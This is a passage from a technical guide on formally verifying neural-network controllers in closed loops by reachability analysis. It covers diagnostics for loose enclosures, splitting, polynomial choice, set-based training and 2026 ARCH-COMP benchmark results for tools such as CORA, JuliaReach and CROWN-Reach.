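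Linear bounds are less flexible than the higher-order polynomials in POLAR-Express, but they are much easier to compute for large networks. They also cover architectures with residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. Branch and bound makes up for some of the lost precision. It splits the initial set into smaller boxes and analyses them in parallel, computing the network's bounds on a GPU and the Taylor models on several CPU threads. With smaller boxes, fewer ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs, and the linear bounds on those that can are tighter.

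Sasaki and colleagues say that a paper on the algorithm was still in preparation at the time of the 2026 competition, but analysts can find the details in the public source code.

Descriptions of the interface between the two parts also disagree. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) states that earlier tools of this type, including POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically pass only intervals between network and plant. The claim does not fit POLAR-Express, whose published algorithm takes a Taylor model as input and returns one. For CROWN-Reach, the claim contradicts the competition report, which the tool's developers co-wrote. Both descriptions of CROWN-Reach may be partly right, because standard CROWN needs a box of inputs. A tool may therefore have to enclose the current states in a box to find the two lines, even if it then substitutes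 the full Taylor model into them.

### DiffReach: flowpipes on a GPU

The same 2026 paper introduces DiffReach, which avoids that box. If the state's Taylor model is c + Az plus a remainder r, DiffReach puts this formula in front of the network as an extra linear layer. It then runs CROWN on the enlarged network, with z and r as inputs. The resulting bounds are functions of z, and because DiffReach requires the upper and lower bounds to have equal slopes, they form a linear Taylor model.

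Ordinary Taylor models are poorly suited to GPUs because the number of terms changes during the computation, and GPUs work best on arrays of fixed size. DiffReach therefore keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, products of a variable with time, and puts everything else into the remainder. For n state variables, storage grows with n², compared with n³ for full quadratic polynomials.

DiffReach computed 100 steps of 0.02 s in about 0.2 s on a model of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables and 18 inputs. A single quadrotor took 0.14 s. In the position variables, the computed set was on average 1.37 times as wide as 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the true excess may be smaller.

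The simple polynomials work less well over long horizons. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, at five times the original horizon, 42 per cent of the computed flowpipes became infinitely large. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced this to 24 per cent. DiffReach may therefore be most useful for training and planning, which need thousands of short flowpipes and their derivatives.

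### Controllers that run an optimiser

Many controllers solve an optimisation problem in every control period instead of using a neural network. They predict the plant's motion a few steps ahead and look for the commands that minimise an objective function. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) extends Verisig to controllers that search by gradient descent, improving the planned commands in a fixed number of small steps.

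The program treats each gradient step as one step of a second, digital system inside the loop, much as the original Verisig treated each layer as a mode. The planned commands become extra state variables, and Taylor models carry them from one gradient step to the next. The program also adapts ideas from Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express. When the remainder of a planned command grows too large, the program moves it into a new variable. It leaves the plant's own variables unchanged, because a box around all the variables would be far too loose. It also keeps the errors in the predicted states symbolic.

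The computation is much harder than for a small network. Le and colleagues analysed a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane and a cart balancing a pole, both for 5 s at ten control periods per second. Each period has five gradient steps for the quadcopter and eight for the cart, so the analysis passes through 250 and 400 steps in total. For the cart, the formula for one gradient component has 31,158 terms in its numerator alone. On a single core, the quadcopter run took 4,237 s and the cart run took 19,570 s.

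The initial sets were also tiny. The quadcopter's starting position could vary by 0.01 mm either way and the cart's by 0.05 mm, with everything else fixed. Le and colleagues call the work a first step. Verisig 2.0 took 697 s on one core to verify a quadrotor steered by a network that imitates an optimising controller. Its starting region was 0.025 wide in two position variables, over a thousand times wider than that of Le and colleagues' quadcopter. The plants and properties differ, but the gap suggests that an analyst who has to verify an optimising controller may do better to train a network to imitate it, then deploy and verify the network.

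## When the enclosure blows up: settings, splitting and easier controllers

When a tool returns "unknown", an analyst should first look for a real violation, then find out why the enclosure is loose, and only then change the settings, because most remedies add a lot of running time and don't help if they address the wrong problem.

### Look for a real violation

Random simulations are the usual start, but each corner of the initial set is worth simulating too. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, JuliaReach falsified two properties by starting from the highest value of every variable. The airplane left its permitted range within seven control periods and a double pendulum within eighteen. CROWN-Reach found the pendulum's violation from the same corner. The competition calls this pendulum's controller "more robust", so simulations are worth running even for controllers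 described that way. A box with n uncertain variables has 2ⁿ corners, or 64 for six variables.

Even if no run violates the property, the spread of the simulations at any moment is a lower limit on the width of the true reachable set. Dividing the computed width by the simulated width shows roughly when the enclosure starts to loosen. If the simulated trajectories spread too far, better settings won't help.

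### Find the source of the growth

The first test is to halve the width of the initial set and compare the widths at a later time.

| Width at the later time | Likely source | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by much more than half | Curvature of the plant, or ReLU neurons whose input can have either sign | Splitting, or a higher order |
| Falls by about half | Real divergence, the wrapping effect, or a lost dependency between state and command | A different set type or tool |
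| Hardly changes | Disturbances, or the solver's own error at each step | Shorter steps or a higher order |

The table is based on how each type of error scales with the width of the set. A linearisation remainder grows with the square of the width, a lost dependency multiplies the width by a fixed factor, and a disturbance adds the same amount regardless of width.

Shrinking the initial set can mislead if it also removes the most dangerous starting states. In the competition's spacecraft docking problem, each of two velocities starts between −0.28 and 0.28, and the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target. JuliaReach could not prove that the spacecraft obeys this speed limit for the full set, but succeeded when the velocities started within ±0.14. At the closest and fastest corner of the full set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so there is almost no margin even at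 time zero. In the smaller set, the starting speed never exceeds 0.198. The success therefore doesn't show that the proof for the full set failed only because the set was too wide. Testing small boxes at several corners of the full set is fairer than testing one small box in the middle.

Next, the analyst should refine only the plant solver, for instance by halving the time step, then restore the old step and refine only the network enclosure. The analyst should compare the widths over the first few control periods, because later a wide command set widens the plant's states and the wider states loosen the network's bounds. If neither refinement helps, precision is probably being lost where the two analyses exchange sets, or where the tool simplifies its sets to save memory. Raising the limit on generators tests whether simplification is the cause.

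### Settings and their costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time steps | Smaller solver error | More steps, and more occasions to simplify the set |
| Higher polynomial order | Closer fit to the plant's motion | Many more terms |
| More generators | Fewer links between variables lost in simplification | Memory and time, especially when the tool multiplies sets |
| Tighter neuron bounds | Smaller error in the commands | Higher-degree polynomials, or a search for better slopes |
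| Splitting | Smaller sets throughout the run | One complete run per piece |

The benefit of a shorter step depends on the method. In the earlier Taylor model of dx/dt = −x, the dropped term was at most 0.000183 for a step of 0.1. Halving the step to 0.05 reduces that bound to 0.000023, so two steps covering the same time add about 0.000046, a quarter of the original error for twice the work. Shortening the step helps CORA's linearisation less, because its main error comes from the width of the set.

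JuliaReach's competition settings show how much the right precision varies between problems, with absolute tolerances ranging from 0.5 for docking to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums. The polynomial order in time was 3 or 5, but the order in the starting state was 1 in every listed run. The developers evidently preferred to split the initial set rather than raise the order in the starting state.

A tool can sometimes verify that a system reaches its target by changing the time at which it checks the enclosure, without making the computation more precise. The competition's wheeled vehicle enters its target only at the end of the run, at t = 10 s. JuliaReach evaluates its Taylor model at exactly that time instead of over the whole last time step, which gives a smaller set with almost no extra computation.

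### Splitting

Splitting is sound because the pieces together cover the initial set, so the property holds if it is verified for every piece. Splitting can also help with deadlines, since each piece may reach the target at a different time. Cutting each of n variables into k pieces requires kⁿ runs. With two pieces per variable, that is 16 runs for four variables and 4,096 for twelve. With eight, it is 4,096 and about 69 billion.

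Competition teams therefore choose the number of pieces separately for each variable and often leave some variables unsplit. The cart with a rotating weight is called TORA in the competition, and is used here with its ReLU controller.

| Problem | Tool | Pieces per variable | Runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | JuliaReach | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 | 66 s |
| TORA | CROWN-Reach | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 | 2.9 s |
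| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 | 825 s |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 | 67 s |
| Wheeled vehicle | JuliaReach | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 3,466 s |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but six start at exactly zero and need no splitting. Splitting each of the other six into eight pieces would have required 262,144 runs. The CROWN-Reach team instead split the three positions into eight pieces each and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. For the wheeled vehicle, the JuliaReach team split the heading into the most pieces, although it varies by only 0.01 radians, probably because a small heading error causes a growing position error as the vehicle drives.

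The number of runs alone is a poor guide to the total time, because CROWN-Reach analyses its pieces in parallel, while JuliaReach ran its 240 TORA pieces one after another. An analyst can decide where to cut by halving one variable's range at a time and seeing which change tightens the result most.

Uniform grids also waste runs on easy parts of the initial set. A recursive scheme starts with the whole set, cuts it in two if the proof fails, and keeps splitting only the pieces that still fail. When CORA splits sets automatically, it does not remove redundant pieces by default. According to Althoff and colleagues, the setting `reductionInterval` turns this removal on and is worth considering when automatic splitting is enabled.

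Splitting the initial set can be impractical when it is far larger than the sets the tool can handle. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property only when the six uncertain variables started within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. Covering the original set with boxes of the smaller size would take 100⁶, or one trillion, runs.

### Short control periods

In CartPole, another competition problem, a cart must balance a pole. The controller reads the state every 0.02 s and the analysis covers 10 s, so the network and the plant solver exchange sets 500 times, compared with 50 in the cruise-control problem. If each exchange widened the set by 1 per cent, 50 exchanges would widen it by a factor of 1.6 and 500 by a factor of 145. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on CartPole because the exchanges are so frequent.

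The property is also strict, requiring the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity to stay within ±0.001 from 8 s to 10 s. The position and the angle can each start anywhere within ±0.1, so the computed set has to shrink a hundredfold in those two dimensions while the errors accumulate.

CORA verified the property in 227 s, but only for an initial set with 40 per cent of the original radius in each of the four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Covering the full set would take three boxes of this size along each dimension, or 81 runs in total. That would take about five hours if every box took as long as the central one, but the outer boxes may well be harder to verify because they start further from balance.

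An analyst cannot lengthen the control period in the model, because the proof would then apply to a different system. But engineers can choose a longer period during design and train the network for it.

### When a higher order makes things worse

Raising the order of a Taylor expansion sometimes makes an enclosure looser. This happens when the set extends farther from the expansion point than the function's nearest complex pole, as in Xie and Alanwar's example of 1/(1 + 25x²). The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has the same problem. Its denominator is zero when e⁻ˣ = −1, so its poles nearest the origin are ±iπ, about 3.14 away.

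Suppose a neuron's input ranges over [−4, 4] and the analysis expands the sigmoid around 0. At the edge of the range, each nonzero term of the Taylor series is eventually (4/π)² ≈ 1.62 times as large as the previous one, so adding terms increases the error. The table gives the largest error on this range for three kinds of polynomial.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
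| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1, so the degree-8 Taylor polynomial is already useless here. Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR-Express can use for its neurons, do improve as the degree rises, but slowly.

Xie and Alanwar's theorem makes the limit precise. Let d be the distance from the centre of the range to the nearest pole, and ε the permitted error. For large degrees N, a Taylor polynomial can cover a half-width of only about

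d · ε^(1/N)

which approaches d but doesn't pass it. A Chebyshev polynomial can cover any width, provided that its degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. It converges as long as the poles stay off the real interval. For an error of one in a million at degree 32, the Taylor polynomial covers about ±2.1 and the Chebyshev polynomial about ±5.1.

For a sigmoid neuron whose input range has centre m, d is √(m² + π²). For tanh, it is √(m² + π²/4). The limit d is therefore smallest when the range is centred on zero, where the function is steepest. An analyst can compare the half-widths of the neurons' input ranges with d before raising the order. If many exceed it, splitting is the better remedy.

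Xie and Alanwar also tested closed loops in discrete time. They advanced the plant with a Runge–Kutta step, a standard numerical approximation, and treated that step as the exact system, so their proofs don't cover the differential equation or the time between steps. Covering both would require a bound on the integration error and an enclosure of the plant's states throughout each step.

Chebyshev polynomials had a much smaller advantage over Taylor polynomials in these loops than for single neurons. At degree 4, they allowed initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide on a pendulum and two oscillators. On TORA, the factor was 1.34 with a sigmoid controller and 1.67 with a tanh controller. At TORA's published initial set, the two methods agreed to eight digits. With the sigmoid controller, Taylor polynomials failed only when the initial box was 76 times its published width, and Chebyshev polynomials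 failed at 102 times. Xie and Alanwar attribute the modest gains to the wrapping effect, which occurs with either kind of polynomial because their method puts boxes around its errors at every step.

Still, the choice between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials can determine whether a tool proves a property. On an oscillator whose damping contains the term 1/(1 + x²), the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev enclosure proved the property. Splitting a similar initial set in two also made the Taylor method work, but took about twice as long. For a single, moderately wide initial set, splitting is therefore probably easier than changing the tool's polynomials.

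### Splitting in the middle of a run

Splitting the initial set helps only indirectly when the enclosure first becomes loose much later. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that can also split the set of states at any later step, or the input range of a single neuron. It represents all the time steps as one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for each step, and bounds every nonlinear part with linear functions. If the resulting bounds don't prove the property, CLIPPER uses their gradients to estimate which split would tighten them most, makes that split and tries again. This is branch and bound, as in α,β-CROWN, but applied to the whole closed loop.

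Akinwande and colleagues compared the two kinds of splitting with the same limit of 96 pieces. Splitting later states as well as the initial set reduced the final volume by a factor of 1.4 for the wheeled vehicle and 1.7 for a rotating rigid body, but the runs took 25 and 15 per cent longer. Volume is the product of the widths of all the variables, four for the vehicle and six for the rigid body, so the sets became only about 8 per cent narrower per variable.

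CLIPPER works in discrete time and replaces each differential equation with forward Euler steps, which assume a constant rate of change within each step. Of 12 instances from the 2025 competition converted this way, CLIPPER computed usable reachable sets for 10 and CORA for 8. The properties in four of CLIPPER's 10 instances don't hold, so it proved six. CLIPPER solved cruise control in 0.5 s, while CORA took 60 s. On the wheeled vehicle, CORA took 13 s and CLIPPER 79 s. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's slower time there to its use of boxes, which fit the set badly when a changing heading rotates it. Neither tool solved the quadrotor or the docking problem.

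### Working backwards from the target

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute sets forwards from the initial states for most of the horizon and backwards from the goal or the unsafe set for the last few steps. The proof succeeds if the forward and backward sets are compatible where they meet.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC's backward analysis computes an inner approximation of the states that lead there, so every state in it is certain to reach the goal. The forward set must lie inside this approximation. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, the backward analysis computes an over-approximation that includes every state that might lead there. The forward set must not intersect it, and the forward sets at all earlier steps must not intersect the unsafe set itself.

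The wheeled vehicle's 50 steps were split into 47 forward and 3 backward. The table gives the times for the largest of three ReLU controllers on each problem. The forward analysis checks both kinds of property in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Wheeled vehicle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
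| Rotating rigid body | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

For the wheeled vehicle, the two FABRIC runs together took 793 s, so the method was 3.7 times faster even with both proofs included. For the rigid body, it was faster only for the avoid property, and both proofs together took twice as long as the forward analysis. On an easy problem like TORA, the backward computation adds time without any benefit. FABRIC, like CLIPPER, analyses discrete-time systems, so its results don't apply directly to flowpipes.

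### Training a controller that is easier to verify

If the project still allows a new controller, retraining can help more than changing any setting. The competition's navigation task compares two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. A robot starts near the point (3, 3) and must be close to the origin after 6 s, with an obstacle between the start and the goal. Developers trained one network with standard reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards, and the other with a method that takes whole sets of states into account.

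CORA needed 412 s and recursive splitting to verify the standard network, but only 2.3 s for the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one, and its time fell from 135 s to 22 s. JuliaReach could verify only the robust network, in 8 s. The comparison covers a single pair of networks, so the size of the gain may differ on other tasks, but three quite different tools all did better on the robust network.

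Set-based training builds the network's enclosure into the training itself. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) surrounds each training input with a small zonotope, passes it through the network and obtains a zonotope Y that contains all the outputs. As Althoff and colleagues describe it, CORA then minimises the loss

(1 − τ) · (error compared with the target) + τ · (size of Y)

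The user chooses τ between 0 and 1. With τ = 0, the size of Y doesn't count.

The second term can change which network has the lower loss. Suppose the target command is 1 and the loss uses the squared error at the centre of Y and half the width of Y. Network A gives outputs between 0.5 and 1.5, centred on the target. Network B gives outputs between 0.9 and 1.3, so its centre is off by 0.1. With τ = 0.5, A has a loss of 0.25 and B a loss of 0.105. Training therefore favours B, which is slightly less accurate but varies much less across the input set. In a closed loop, B turns a given set of states into a smaller set of commands than A would.

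Ordinary training computes one gradient for each input, which gives the direction in which to improve the output, but set-based training computes a set of gradients, one for every possible output in Y. The gradients for the size term point towards the centre of Y, so following them shrinks the set.

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the method to controllers that learn from rewards. An actor network chooses the command, and a critic network estimates how much reward that command will eventually bring. The set-based loss pulls the critic's whole set of estimates towards the target value, and its gradients pass back through the critic to the actor. CORA can train both networks with sets, or only the actor.

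The main drawback is lower accuracy, since a large τ favours a controller that hardly reacts to its inputs, and a controller has to react to steer. Retraining also produces a new network, so every property the old one satisfied needs a new proof.

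## Benchmark results: which tool has verified what

Most published comparisons of these tools come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition with separate categories for linear plants, nonlinear plants and plants steered by neural networks. The teams in each category write a joint report.

SpaceEx and Flow* no longer compete in ARCH-COMP. SpaceEx took part in the linear category in 2021, but the *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Althoff, Forets and colleagues, 2023) lists only CORA, JuliaReach and Verse as entrants. In 2025 and 2026 only CORA and JuliaReach entered. Flow* was one of six tools for nonlinear plants in the *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020). It was unable to take part the next year, according to the *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (2021), and did not compete in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

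No recent result therefore compares SpaceEx, Flow* and CORA directly, but other tools still use the methods behind SpaceEx and Flow*. JuliaReach includes the support-function algorithm of Le Guernic and Girard, on which SpaceEx is based, and its nonlinear solver uses Taylor models, as Flow* does. CROWN-Reach calls Flow* directly.

### Linear plants

The table gives running times in seconds from the 2026 report by Althoff, Carraro and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no result.

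| Problem | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading through a block | 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Heat spreading through a block | 125,000 | 1,193 | – |
| Vibrating beam, constant load | 2,000 | 37 | 3.7 |
| Vibrating beam, varying load | 2,000 | 68 | 869 |
| Car brake with a sampled controller | 4 and a clock | 23 | 0.1 |

In the heat problem, each variable is the temperature at one point of a grid, and the property concerns only the centre point. CORA can therefore combine support functions with a method that approximates the matrix exponential's effect without storing the whole matrix. In the 2025 report on linear plants, CORA took 2,447 s for 125,000 variables, so the newer algorithm halved its time. JuliaReach also handled this size, in 3,180 s, but only at instants 0.02 time units apart. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables, for which the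 full matrix would need eight terabytes.

The load is uncertain by 1 per cent in both versions of the beam benchmark. JuliaReach is ten times faster than CORA when the load stays constant, but CORA is 13 times faster when the load can change at any moment. In that case, JuliaReach needs a time step of 10⁻⁹ s, or ten million steps for a horizon of 0.01 s.

The brake problem is the most similar of these to a neural network loop, because a conventional controller reads the state every 0.0001 s and the model switches 1,001 times. JuliaReach has a special algorithm for switches at known times, which probably explains its large lead.

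Developers tune their tools for all these problems in advance. To test the tools without tuning, the organisers also generate random linear plants on the competition server and place the unsafe sets next to a computed reachable set. In 2026, CORA solved all six plants, which had 10 to 5,000 variables, in at most 46 s each. JuliaReach has times for the three smallest, but one is doubtful because the report gives 779 s for the plant with 100 variables and also mentions that the program crashed on it. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues consider the random plants the best available measure of how a tool performs in practice, and CORA is clearly ahead on these.

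### Nonlinear plants

Six tools entered the nonlinear category in 2026, according to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026). Four of them compute flowpipes: Ariadne, CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex, which makes standard Runge–Kutta integration formulas rigorous. Times are again in seconds.

| Problem | State variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
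| Enzyme model, start within ±0.01 | 7 | 24 | 9.3 | 12 | 1.1 |
| Enzyme model, start within ±0.1 | 7 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Car following a planned path | 10 | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 algebraic equations | – | 299 | – | – |

JuliaReach is the fastest on the first four problems, and its sets are also the tightest on the enzyme model. For the larger initial set, the final range of the variable being checked is 0.031 wide with JuliaReach, 0.060 with CORA, 0.21 with Ariadne and 2.07 with DynIbex. JuliaReach got this result using polynomials of only first order in the starting state.

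The oscillators took much more effort with CORA, whose team split the initial set into 13 parts and added two artificial guards to flatten the set as it passed through them. The report's text says numerical problems kept CORA from finishing, although the table and the settings describe a completed run. The same sentence appears in the 2025 report on nonlinear plants, so it is probably left over from an earlier year.

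JuliaReach's lead on the car is less clear-cut because it solved an easier problem. It can only treat the car's disturbances as unknown constants, although they may change at any moment. On the power grid, CORA was the only tool to finish. JuliaReach does not support the model's mix of differential and algebraic equations, and DynIbex covered only a tenth of the 5 s horizon.

The other two entrants use other kinds of proof, which are sometimes better than a flowpipe. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function with a level set that separates the initial states from the unsafe ones and that no trajectory can cross. In 4.4 s, it proved that the enzyme model is safe for all time. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 0.2 s to prove that the sum of the three concentrations in a chemical reaction never changes, because their rates of change add up to exactly zero. The flowpipe tools took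 between 25 and 6,432 s to show that the sum stays nearly constant for 40 s.

### Closed loops in 2026

The neural network category had 12 problems and four tools. Each team submitted its tool in a Docker image, which bundles the tool with the software it needs, and all four ran on one server with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The table shows the verdicts and times that Sasaki and colleagues report for nine instances. The results for immrax apply to continuous feedback, not to sample-and-hold.

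| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (ACC) | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | verified, 9.0 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 66 s | – |
| TORA, tanh controller | verified, 2.4 s | verified, 5.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.04 s |
| Wheeled vehicle | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 11 s | verified, 7.1 s | – |
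| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s | – |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s | – |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |

Several problems have variants, which bring the total to 23 instances. CORA attempted all of them and reached a verdict on 21, although its CartPole proof covers only a smaller initial set. CROWN-Reach reached a verdict on 21 of the 22 it attempted, and JuliaReach on 15 of 17. On sample-and-hold loops, these tools never gave opposite verdicts on the same instance.

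Neither CORA nor CROWN-Reach was better on every benchmark. CORA was about a hundred times faster on the quadrotor, where CROWN-Reach had to analyse 1,024 pieces, but CORA could not prove the property of the "less robust" double pendulum. Between them, they settled every instance except docking and the full version of CartPole.

### What remained unsolved

In the docking problem, the plant is linear, with four state variables, and the network has two layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but that may be only part of the reason. The CORA team reports that its reachable set explodes over the 40 s, which would prevent it from verifying almost any property. JuliaReach did verify the speed limit for a smaller range of initial velocities, so the nonlinear formula alone does not make verification impossible.

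VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance problem, also remains partly open. Every second, one of nine networks advises the pilot to climb, descend or hold, and the pilot picks one of up to three accelerations that fit the advice. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft above or below an intruder for ten seconds, whatever the pilot picks. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed only two fixed rules for the pilot's choice, which are to always take the middle acceleration or to always take the one that leads closest to the intruder.

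A violation under either rule disproves the original property, so the property is false for three of the four initial climb rates. For the fourth, −19.5 ft/s, both tools proved both rules safe, but a pilot could mix accelerations in ways that neither rule covers. There are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of choices. JuliaReach analysed the middle rule in 0.02 s, so checking every sequence individually might be feasible.

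The verdicts have hardly changed since 2025. The problems were the same, and Sasaki and colleagues call the results of the four returning tools essentially unchanged. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list a fifth tool, NNV, in 2025, but it did not take part in 2026. The main difference is that JuliaReach is faster. Its time fell from 232 to 66 s on TORA with the ReLU controller and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor-model libraries after changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old code, so part of the gain may be a return to earlier speed.

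All of these systems are small. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane's controller has the most inputs (12) and outputs (6). Verifiers that analyse a network on its own can handle much larger networks, and CORA handled a linear plant with 125,000 variables, so the difficulty comes mainly from the repeated exchange between network and plant.

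### The 2023 comparison of seven tools

POLAR-Express did not take part in 2026, but Wang and colleagues, who developed it, included it in a comparison of seven tools in 2023. The baseline that passed only command ranges settled just 2 of the 29 cases. These results support the functional approach, but Wang and colleagues also chose the settings for the rival tools. Developers know their own tool best, so such a comparison tends to favour it even if they make an honest effort with the others.

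The 2026 competition provides a partial check on the main conclusion of Wang and colleagues, because the CROWN-Reach team tuned its own tool. CROWN-Reach combines nearly the same parts as the baseline but passes functions instead of ranges, and it reached a verdict on almost every instance it attempted. It also splits the initial set, so its success can't be attributed to the functions alone, but the contrast with the baseline still supports the conclusion.

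CORA's result on the quadrotor suggests the opposite, since Wang and colleagues class CORA as a range tool. They report about 1,000 s for POLAR-Express on a quadrotor, using one thread, while CORA needed 33 s in 2026. These times are not directly comparable. The plants and networks are the same size, but POLAR-Express and CORA ran on different computers, and the initial set matters at least as much as size. JuliaReach, for example, fails on the competition's full initial set but takes 10 s when each uncertain variable has a hundredth of its range. A fairer comparison is with CROWN-Reach, a functional tool that took 3,466 s on the same problem and server as CORA. Passing functions therefore has a clear advantage over passing plain ranges, but not necessarily over passing polynomial zonotopes.

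### How far the times can be trusted

In the *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner (2026) rated all four closed-loop tools repeatable, so others can reproduce the results from the published code. Using those results to predict how a tool will do on a new problem is harder.

Each team tunes its own tool, and the published times leave out the hours or days this takes. The CORA team, for example, adjusted its settings for every problem. The same 12 problems have been in use since 2024, so the teams have had three years to find good settings. The random linear plants avoid this bias, but there is no randomized test for closed loops.

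Run times also depend on the server. If CROWN-Reach kept all 64 cores busy on the quadrotor, the run would take almost eight hours on an eight-core machine instead of 58 minutes. Programming languages also affect the times, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, so a factor of two between CORA in MATLAB and JuliaReach in Julia means little. The competition's reports do not rank the tools, partly because the choice of problems favours some of them.

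### Choosing a tool

The verdicts and the large differences in time are still a good basis for a first choice.

| Situation | Try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear plant, no network | CORA | Solved all the random plants without manual tuning |
| Linear plant that switches at known times | JuliaReach | 0.1 s against 23 s on the brake |
| Nonlinear plant, no network | JuliaReach | Fastest on four of the five problems above |
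| Differential and algebraic equations together | CORA | Only tool to finish the power grid |
| Closed loop, sigmoid or tanh network | JuliaReach, then CORA | Both TORA proofs took JuliaReach under 0.2 s |
| Closed loop, ReLU network | CROWN-Reach or CORA | JuliaReach had to split TORA into 240 boxes |
| Closed loop, about 12 state variables | CORA | 33 s on the quadrotor |

The activation function can rule out a tool. RINO and the original Verisig do not accept ReLU networks, while POLAR-Express accepts any continuous activation function. POLAR-Express is also worth trying if the loop contains nonlinear preprocessing or postprocessing.

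For a large initial set, the choice of tool depends on how many variables are uncertain. With two or three, CROWN-Reach can split their ranges and analyse the pieces in parallel. With six or more, it is better to use a tool that can handle the whole set at once, as CORA did for the quadrotor. A plant with dozens of state variables is larger than any in the competition, but DiffReach has handled 72 over a short horizon, and the interval method behind immrax has handled 200.

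Short control periods are difficult for every tool, and only CORA has even a partial proof for CartPole. immrax is very fast and avoids the repeated exchange. Its result can show whether a sampled design looks promising but proves nothing about the sampled system.

With any of these tools, the competition problem most similar to the new system is a good starting point, because the teams publish their settings for each problem. Most of the successful runs took under a minute, so trying a second tool when the first returns "unknown" usually takes little time.

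## Checking a result before relying on it

A proof covers the model the analyst entered into the tool, which may differ from the one they intended, and it depends on the tool working correctly. Even if the proof is correct and the model is the intended one, the real machine may behave differently.

### Did the tool analyse the right system?

In the 2026 competition, immrax falsified a property that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified. The property requires a pendulum that starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to immrax being run with continuous feedback, whereas the specified controller reads the state every 0.05 s. The two verdicts can therefore both be right, each for its own type of feedback. In a simulation with continuous feedback from the highest starting angle and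 speed, the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 s. The specified controller probably brings it into range sooner because each command is held until the next reading. As the pendulum swings towards upright, the held command still corresponds to a larger angle and so pushes harder.

If a small change in timing reverses the verification result, the margin must be thin. A real controller also takes time to compute and never reads its sensors at perfectly regular intervals, so a reviewer should ask whether the proof allows for these effects.

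immrax's result on another problem, the attitude control of a rotating body, is unusable as it stands. The results table marks the property as falsified, but according to the accompanying text immrax verified it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had already listed the problem in 2025 as one where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which favours the table, but only a new run of the code could settle the matter.

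In the VerticalCAS problem, the result can also depend on which fixed rule a tool uses to choose the pilot's acceleration. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the property under the middle rule and falsify it under the worst-case rule. JuliaReach analyses only the middle rule, so a reader who saw only its "verified" result could mistake an unsafe case for a safe one.

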